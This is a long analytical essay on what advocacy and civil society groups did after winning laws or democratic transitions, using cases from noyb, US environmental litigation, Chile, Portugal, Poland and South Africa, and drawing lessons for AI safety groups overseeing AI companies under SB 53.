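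During that case noyb did almost everything that advocates of quiet work advise against. In October 2021 it published the Irish regulator's draft decision, which accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. The regulator then asked noyb to sign a confidentiality agreement. When noyb refused, the regulator excluded it from the rest of the procedure, and noyb reported the regulator to Austrian anti-corruption prosecutors.

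The complaints succeeded anyway. Other European regulators overruled the Irish one on the central point, and in January 2023 it fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €390 million, including €210 million for Facebook. Noyb had lost its access through confrontation, but the GDPR let regulators in other countries influence the result. A group that came into conflict with California's attorney general would have no similar body to overrule the decision.

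In 2021 the privacy group noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies whose cookie banners it considered illegal and gave them a month to correct the problems. It included instructions for complying, which made the threat more effective. By noyb's own count, companies fixed 42% of the violations in that time, and noyb then filed 422 formal complaints. But enforcement remained slow and uneven, and noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

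### Environmental groups that sued and groups that negotiated

American environmentalists used marches, lawsuits and the first Earth Day to press for the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972. Both laws let citizens sue polluters if the government does not. Under the Clean Water Act, factories must regularly report what they discharge, and the reports are public. A group can compare a report with the factory's permit, give 60 days' notice and go to court.

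*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, a 2000 Supreme Court case, shows why that right can matter. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina that exceeded its limit for mercury 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, the company asked the state to sue it first, because a state lawsuit, if diligently pursued, would have blocked theirs. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period.

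A federal judge ruled that the state had not pursued the case diligently, so the groups could continue. The judge eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800, about four times the state's settlement but less than half of the roughly $1.1 million that Laidlaw had saved by breaking the rules. Penalties in such suits go to the US Treasury, though groups that win can recover their legal costs. SB 53 does not allow citizen suits, so a weak settlement with an AI company would probably be final.

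Officials sometimes want outside pressure. Andrews and Edwards cite Paul Sabatier's 1975 study of the federal air pollution agency, whose administrators paid for local workshops on air quality. They hoped to build public support that would make tougher enforcement politically easier.

Among environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund (now Earthjustice) continued to specialise in litigation. The Environmental Defense Fund also began by suing, but from the 1980s it worked more with companies. In 1990 it formed a task force with McDonald's, without taking the company's money, and McDonald's soon agreed to stop using polystyrene hamburger boxes. The fund later credited the partnership with eliminating 300 million pounds of packaging over ten years.

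Grassroots activists had already spent several years campaigning against those boxes under the name McToxics. They had good reason to feel that the Environmental Defense Fund got the credit for a concession they had forced. McDonald's may have preferred negotiating with the fund because the alternative was more protest, and the fund may have kept it from replacing the boxes with something just as wasteful.

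### Can one organisation do both jobs?

Some organisations can clearly do more than one kind of work. The Mississippi movements that both protested and negotiated had more influence than those with fewer options, and the Environmental Defense Fund moved from lawsuits to partnerships without giving up lawsuits entirely. But Better Markets, Finance Watch and noyb all began as specialists, and the coalitions that had fought for new laws did not have to become law firms or teams of derivatives experts. No study described here compares otherwise similar groups that did and did not divide the work, so the choice depends largely on practical limits.

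Skills are the most obvious limit. Andrews and Edwards note that monitoring a policy takes sustained effort and often highly professional work. People who are good at organising marches may not want to read a 200-page system card, and those who enjoy that work may be poor speakers. A large group can employ both kinds of people, but a group as small as Encode may have to choose between them.

Members can also object to a new role. *Civic Feedbacks* argues that how an organisation involves its supporters affects what its leaders can do later, including whether those supporters will follow them to new issues. People who joined PauseAI to stop the development of advanced AI might see a year spent improving an incident form as a betrayal. Groups with a single, overarching demand may find it especially hard to change roles. Rochon and Mazmanian, as summarised by Andrews and Edwards, found that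 campaigners against toxic waste gained considerable leverage by joining local regulatory bodies. They contrasted these campaigners with an antinuclear movement that pursued one goal.

Funding affects how long a group can keep watching. In its first 18 months Finance Watch spent €330,000 on communications, meetings and research, while Deutsche Bank spent €1.99 million on European lobbying in 2012 alone, according to SPERI's *EU mortgage reforms and the shifting power of civil society*. Donors may pay for a dramatic campaign but lose interest by the fifth year of enforcing the law. Other sources of money also have drawbacks. Finance Watch has received EU grants, which could make it reluctant to offend the Commission, and Better Markets relied early on money from a hedge fund manager, Michael Masters. Small donations from members, on which noyb depends heavily, give a group more independence,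 but only a group that the public has heard of can raise them.

A campaign group's legal status can force it to divide work with other organisations. In 1966 the Sierra Club published newspaper advertisements against dams that would have flooded parts of the Grand Canyon, and the US tax authorities stopped treating gifts to it as tax-deductible. The club could then lobby freely, while separate organisations raised charitable money and went to court. American charities face limits on lobbying for legislation, but comments on a regulator's draft rules generally do not count towards those limits. A charity that has to restrict its lobbying for a bill can therefore still do a great deal of work on how the law is implemented.

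Campaigners who win a right to sue must meet different requirements. To sue over pollution, an American environmental group usually needs at least one member affected by it, such as someone who has stopped fishing in a river, so an expert group with no members may have to find a partner. European law lets qualifying nonprofits represent people whose data a company has misused. The Midas Project can report a missing risk tier to California's attorney general without having members or clients. If legislators ever let outsiders enforce SB 53 in court, the group would need litigators, money for several years of appeals and perhaps a client to do so.

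## What became of civil society groups after transitions to democracy?

In many new democracies, protest declined soon after the dictatorship fell, and the groups that had opposed it lost members, leaders and influence. Some groups kept protesting, though, and ordinary marches and strikes don't seem to have endangered democracy. Violence and attempts to shut rivals out of politics were more common where democracy failed.

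A political transition is the period between one regime breaking down and the next becoming established. Campaigners are then in a similar position to a group that has just won a law, but their role changes more sharply. Unions, churches, students and opposition parties can all agree that a dictator must go. Once he has gone, they have to deal with a state they helped create, and some of their former leaders may be running it.

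### Why protest fades after a breakthrough

The classic account of transitions to democracy is O'Donnell and Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which draws mainly on Latin America and southern Europe. In their account, a transition usually begins when the regime's own supporters split over whether to ease repression. People test the new limits, and when the police leave the first protesters alone, others join them. Unions, neighbourhood groups and human rights organisations reappear and soon demand an end to the regime instead of a gentler version of it. O'Donnell and Schmitter called this the resurrection of civil society.

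Dictators often mistake silence for support. *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* (Mainwaring, 1989) gives the example of Bolivia's president, Hugo Banzer, who began moving towards elections in 1977 without believing he had been defeated.

O'Donnell and Schmitter thought such an upsurge never lasted. Officials repressed some groups and co-opted others, activists grew tired, and former allies quarrelled over policy. Some people left in disgust at the compromises their leaders had made with the old regime. Elections then shifted attention to political parties, which needed votes more than crowds.

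These coalitions quarrel because their members often agree on little except whom they oppose. *Promoting Peace and Democracy after Nonviolent Action Campaigns* (Pinckney, 2022) describes how mainstream parties, human rights groups, ethnic organisations and Maoist rebels in Nepal combined against King Gyanendra in 2006, then fell into infighting once he had lost power. Victory can also change a movement's leaders. Frederick Chiluba, a Zambian union leader, defended democratic rights in opposition but began suppressing his own opponents soon after taking office.

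But a movement can be active without being visible. In *Where Did the Revolution Go?*, della Porta asks whether these movements seem to disappear partly because journalists and scholars turn their attention to elections and ordinary politics. She also expects movements to leave traces in the new regime that wouldn't show up in a count of marches, such as stronger rights to protest and more ways for citizens to reach officials.

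### Chile's poor neighbourhoods after Pinochet

Chile is one of the best-studied cases of demobilisation, the decline of protest and organised participation after a period of intense activity. Residents of Santiago's poor neighbourhoods joined national protests against General Pinochet's dictatorship between 1983 and 1986. Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988, and by the time an elected government took office in 1990, much of the neighbourhood movement had become inactive.

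Patricia Hipsher's article *Democratization and the Decline of Urban Social Movements in Chile and Spain* (1996) attributes this to strategy and values. Sperberg, in *El significado de la sociedad civil para los pobres urbanos en Chile*, summarises three reasons Hipsher gives for the Chileans' moderation. Mass protest had failed to bring Pinochet down. Then, as political parties prepared for elections, neighbourhood organisations adapted to the way the parties worked. People also feared a return to the polarisation that had preceded the 1973 military coup.

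The first two reasons were mainly strategic, since activists had seen one method fail and the parties offered another. The fear of polarisation was also strategic, but it led activists to value moderation for its own sake too. Someone who partly blamed political extremism for the coup might avoid a disruptive protest even if it was likely to work.

Spain's neighbourhood associations had campaigned for better housing and services under General Franco. After the local elections of 1979, left-wing parties ran many of the big cities, and some of the associations' leaders took jobs in the town halls. This gave the town halls officials who knew what the neighbourhoods needed, but it left the associations with fewer experienced people.

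Sperberg accepts part of Hipsher's explanation but thinks it exaggerates the change. He sees the confrontational protests of the 1980s as the exception in a long tradition of the Chilean poor making demands on the state, and the apparent passivity after 1990 as a return to normal. He also found that many of the urban poor were active. Of those he studied, 16% took part in confrontational action and another 25% combined it with work through official channels, such as residents' councils. Only 8% were inactive, though another 26% did nothing except vote.

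How much demobilisation there was depends on how it is defined. *La desmovilización social de los márgenes urbanos* (Escoffier, 2023) uses a strict definition, under which people have demobilised if they no longer collectively challenge institutions. A neighbourhood association that met every week but only handed out welfare forms would count as demobilised, as would an AI advocacy group that attended every meeting of an official committee but never objected to anything.

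Escoffier interviewed 32 residents, community leaders and social service workers in two poor Santiago neighbourhoods. In one of them, Nuevo Amanecer, most community leaders left their organisations after the transition or were co-opted by politicians. Local groups came to depend on public money, which officials could use to reward cooperative leaders and discipline difficult ones. Escoffier argues that groups can escape this if they have other funding, powerful allies and their own ways of training leaders.

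That argument is plausible, but both neighbourhoods had demobilised, so the interviews can't show whether groups with independent money did better. Other parts of Santiago stayed active. Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, describes continued organising in the eastern district of Peñalolén and notes that academic accounts of the 1990s emphasised demobilisation.

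### Portugal's revolution and Spain's reform

If confrontation during a transition weakened civil society afterwards, Portugal should have ended up with weaker organisations than Spain. Junior army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in April 1974, and huge numbers of people then occupied land, factories and houses. Spain also had waves of protest after Franco died in 1975, but politicians from the old regime and the opposition negotiated most of the change between themselves.

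Fernandes (2012), in *Civil Society after Dictatorship*, argues that Portugal's more disruptive transition to democracy left it with a more politically engaged civil society than Spain's. Portuguese associations dealt more with national politics, while Spanish ones tended to be local and less political. Unions and professional associations were stronger in Portugal, and neighbourhood and local cultural groups were stronger in Spain.

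In a later paper, *Patterns of civil society after authoritarianism*, Fernandes suggests three ways a revolution can have this effect. First, ordinary people help write the new rules, so their organisations get legal recognition and public resources. Second, redistribution gives poorer people more means to organise. Third, politicians and citizens come to accept popular action as a normal way to change society.

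Portugal did not start with a stronger tradition of joining associations than Spain. In the early 1930s, Spain had one association for every 1,556 people, while Portugal had one for every 6,436. As late as 1973, only 1% of Portuguese survey respondents thought forming an organised group was a worthwhile way to influence the government.

The figures for the democratic period are less clear. In 1990 the World Values Survey found that 36% of Portuguese people and 24% of Spaniards belonged to an organisation. But other surveys, which Fernandes used in the 2012 paper, put Spain ahead that year, by 27% to 24%. The union figures are more consistent. Several sources put the unionised share of the workforce around 1990 well higher in Portugal than in Spain, at 32% against 18% in one of them.

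It is harder to say how far Spanish unions declined after the transition, because the figures in Fernandes's two papers are so different. The earlier paper reports that 27.4% of workers belonged to a union in 1977, while the later one gives a figure of 0.9% for 1978, so they almost certainly measured different things. The papers also disagree about how long the effect of Portugal's revolution lasted. The earlier one says it had faded by the late 1990s, and the later one says Portugal's lead returned in the 2000s.

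Even with these problems, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a disruptive beginning must leave outsiders with a smaller role later. It also suggests that timing matters, because Portuguese groups were strongest while politicians were still designing the new institutions. Brazil's unions benefited from similar timing in the 1980s. According to Pinckney, they kept up pressure while legislators drafted a new constitution, which protected the right to strike.

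The equivalent for AI groups would be to ask for outsiders' rights while a bill is still being negotiated. Letting outsiders sue under SB 53 would now take another bill, which the same companies would probably oppose and which would probably get less public attention.

### Poland's strikes against its own government

Poland's Communist government and the Solidarity movement negotiated an end to one-party rule in 1989. Della Porta calls this a "participated pact", in which reformers inside the regime bargained with moderates from a strong movement. She contrasts it with Czechoslovakia and East Germany, where short, intense waves of protest brought the regimes down. She expects movements that brought down a regime through protest to win broader rights than movements that made a pact with it.

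Poland's movement stayed active after its pact. In *Rebellious Civil Society* (1999), Grzegorz Ekiert and Jan Kubik found frequent protest from 1989 to 1993, much of it by unions. Workers struck and marched over pay, jobs and the painful move to a market economy. Their protests were mostly peaceful and sought changes in the new government's policies rather than a return to one-party rule.

Ekiert and Kubik saw protest as a normal part of how Polish groups bargained with the state. Unions competed for members and had few reliable ways to negotiate with ministers, so a strike was often the best way to get an answer. If this explanation is right, officials could have reduced protest by giving the unions a proper place to negotiate. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly thought that shutting watchdogs out would make them more aggressive.

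Solidarity itself suffered most. Its leaders had at first asked workers to be patient with a government that came from their own movement. But in May 1993 Solidarity's members of parliament proposed the vote of no confidence that brought down Hanna Suchocka's government, and successors of the old Communist party won the election that followed. Polish democracy survived, but Solidarity had helped its old opponents return to office. An AI group that attacks a sympathetic official for doing too little takes a similar risk if the likely replacement would do less.

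### South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign

Many South African groups had spent decades fighting apartheid when the African National Congress won the first democratic election in 1994. Some of their leaders joined the new government, and foreign donors redirected money from the groups to the state. The political scientist Adam Habib described what followed in *State-Civil Society Relations in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (2003).

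Habib found that civil society had split into groups with very different relationships to the state. Professional nonprofits worked with officials, often under contract to deliver services. Small community associations, with little outside support, helped poor people survive. New social movements opposed the government's economic and social policies. Habib thought this variety was healthy, because a democracy needs some organisations that cooperate with the state and others that resist it.

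The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) did both. Activists founded it in December 1998 to get affordable medicine to people with HIV, and many of its members supported the ANC. Its first big legal fight was on the government's side. Pharmaceutical companies had sued to block a law that would make medicines cheaper, and the TAC joined the case to defend the law and organised protests against the companies. The companies dropped the case in April 2001.

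A few months later the TAC sued the government over its limits on nevirapine, a drug that can reduce the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby during birth. The health ministry allowed public hospitals to provide it at only two sites in each province. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the Constitutional Court ruled that this restriction violated the right to health care and ordered the government to make the drug more widely available.

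The ruling covered only the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies, so the campaign continued. Thousands marched on parliament in February 2003 to demand treatment for adults, and the TAC began civil disobedience the next month. In August the cabinet told the health ministry to prepare a national treatment programme. The TAC also taught patients how the medicines worked, and some of its leaders later served on the national AIDS council.

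Each method made up for a weakness in the others. The lawsuit won a court order that ministers had to obey, but a court can't check every clinic. The TAC's members could report clinics that had no medicine, and its marches put political pressure on ministers not to delay. Its help in the case against the drug companies also made it harder for ministers to dismiss the group as an enemy of the new democracy, though some remained hostile for years.

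The TAC's history shows that a group can defend a government against an industry, then take the same government to court, and still get a place on an official body later. One success doesn't show that combining litigation, protest and cooperation usually works, and the TAC had advantages that most watchdogs lack. South Africa's constitution includes a right to health care, the court was independent, and millions of people had a personal reason to care about the result.

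### Which kinds of protest went with failed transitions?

Pinckney's 2022 study is a useful check on case studies, which tend to feature memorable successes and disasters. It covers 72 transitions between 1945 and 2019, all of which began when a mainly nonviolent campaign brought down a regime. Researchers recorded about 1,600 later events, including marches, strikes, sit-ins and riots. Of the transitions, 37 ended in at least an electoral democracy and five in a fully closed autocracy.

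Most of the transitions lasted about two years. Protest was heaviest in the first month, with an average of 2.5 events, and then declined steadily, as O'Donnell and Schmitter would have expected. The average transition had about 22 protest events, but Egypt had 305 between 2011 and 2013, and five countries had none on record.

The total number of events had no significant relationship with how democratic a country became, even after Pinckney controlled for income, the earlier level of democracy, the level in the surrounding region and change over time. These data give a group no reason to think that either more or less protest is better.

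The type of event mattered more. Pinckney counts an event as "maximalist" if it involves violence or if its organisers want to narrow political competition or seize power for their own faction. In Nepal in 1990, for example, protesters tried to stop monarchists from forming a party, and in Burkina Faso people occupied a television station to declare an opposition leader president. Ordinary protests and strikes are not maximalist, even when they are disruptive.

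Transitions that failed to produce a democracy averaged 8.37 maximalist events, compared with 4.68 in those that succeeded. The association remained after Pinckney controlled for the same factors. When he excluded maximalist events, countries with more mobilisation tended to have better democracies, though they were no more likely to reach the minimum standard for one.

Thailand shows how maximalist tactics, which can bring down a dictator, can also make it impossible for an elected government to work. A movement helped drive out Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, and the country then divided into two camps. Each used marches and occupations to stop the other from governing, until the army took over in 2014.

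Earlier research used the word "maximalist" differently. According to Mainwaring, the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell used it in 1979 for opponents who refused to negotiate anything with a dictatorship and generally had little commitment to democracy. A group could be maximalist in that sense without using violence. Someone who overlooks this difference could easily misuse Pinckney's result against any campaigner who makes an uncompromising demand.

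Egypt may account for much of the gap between the averages. The 35 failed transitions had about 293 maximalist events in total. If 100 of Egypt's 305 events were maximalist, which is only a guess, the other 34 failed transitions would average about 5.7, and the gap between failed and successful transitions would shrink from 3.7 events to about one.

### Why workers did better

Workers and unions were the most active identifiable group, with more than three events per transition. The larger their share of the events, the more democratic the country tended to be afterwards. Religious groups' involvement was associated with less democracy. Of their events, 43.8% were maximalist, compared with only 6.5% of workers' events.

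Pinckney argues that unions have members, leaders and money before a transition starts and still have them after the excitement ends, so they can hold new leaders to account for years. This applies best to independent unions, since a state-controlled union may have many members but no freedom to mobilize them.

Strikes also seem to be safer than marches. After a month without protests, the chance of a violent event was about 6%. A single demonstration raised the next month's chance to nearly 11%, but strikes and boycotts had no such effect. One reason is that governments repressed about a third of protests and sit-ins but only 18% of strikes and boycotts, and repression tends to provoke more violence. Pinckney warns against concluding that activists should give up marching.

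All these results are correlations. A transition that is already failing may drive people to violence, which would produce the same pattern as violence causing the failure. The researchers relied on news reports and scholarly accounts, which tend to cover violence more than peaceful protest. They also couldn't establish whether about 1,200 of the 1,600 events aimed to widen or narrow political participation, so the count of maximalist events may miss some.

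The sample also leaves out 11 transitions that researchers ran out of time to include, among them South Korea's, Indonesia's and two in Ukraine. Pinckney found no systematic difference between these and the rest, but 11 cases could matter in a sample this small. Campaigns that never brought down a regime are missing too, so the data can't show whether maximalism helps or hurts a movement before its first victory.

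An earlier study suggests that participation in general matters more than protest alone. In *From Dissent to Democracy?*, Pinckney (2018) used a broader measure of mobilisation that included participation in civil society organisations, and found that it was strongly and consistently associated with democracy. Maximalism was again negatively associated with democracy. Pinckney had also expected a new government's treatment of officials left over from the old regime to matter, but it made no consistent difference.

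### Mass protest worked best in one period

Even the power of mass campaigns to start a transition seems to depend on the period. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied non-democracies from 1900 to 2019. They tested whether these countries were more likely to become democracies during a mass campaign for democracy, or in the two years after one, than at other times.

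Dahl and colleagues found the effect over the period as a whole, but when they let it vary from year to year, it appeared only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with a peak just before 2000. That peak would have been noticeably flatter only if more than 20 of the successful campaigns had failed. The later decline is a little less certain, since about ten more successes after 2010 would have reduced it substantially.

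Dahl and colleagues think the choices of ruling elites and foreign support probably explain why campaigns worked less well after 2010, though they describe their evidence as suggestive. When the United States pressed Ferdinand Marcos to hold early elections in the Philippines, for example, his allies had more reason to abandon him. Campaign size and repression don't explain the decline, because campaigns grew larger after 2010 and the governments that faced them used less physical repression than in the 1980s. The kinds of countries where people protested don't explain it either.

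The study covers transitions to democracy, so it offers no direct guidance on what groups should do afterwards. But it does give a reason to be cautious about generalising from the famous cases of Chile, Poland and South Africa. All three became democracies during the favourable decades, when foreign governments and local elites were unusually willing to accept change. Campaigners there may have had room to protest afterwards that later campaigners would lack in a harsher period.

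### What carries over to overseeing AI companies

Of these patterns, the break-up of coalitions probably applies best to AI safety advocacy. Members of Encode's coalition agreed to oppose federal pre-emption, but they may find it much harder to agree on what a federal law should require.

The case for restraint is weaker for AI safety groups than it was for Chileans. Chileans had reason to fear that too much protest would provoke another coup, so moderation helped to protect what they had won. AI safety groups also fear a disaster, but they expect it to come from a powerful model, and a peaceful march is unlikely to make that model more dangerous. If an AI law fails, campaigners will usually still be free to try again.

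A fallen dictator may go into exile, but an AI company stays in business after a law passes. It still has its lobbyists, and the regulator needs its cooperation to learn anything about its models. Advocacy groups therefore face the same well-funded opponent for years, so the endurance of unions is a better model for them than the brief unity of a revolution.

This difference also limits what counts as maximalism in disputes over AI. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence is a drastic demand, but it is not maximalist in Pinckney's sense because it would restrict a technology and leave people free to vote, organise and stand for office. The petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house would count as maximalist because it was violent, even though no advocacy group organised it.

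Transitions to democracy also have a clearer beginning than changes in AI policy. Egyptians knew their situation had changed when President Mubarak resigned in February 2011. AI policy has had no such moment, so advice to protest before a transition and negotiate after it is hard for AI safety groups to follow.

The biggest difference for AI safety groups may be who holds the information. A South African patient could see that a clinic had no nevirapine, and a Polish worker knew how much they were paid. The public could not see what OpenAI's agents did during testing, and a march could not have revealed it.
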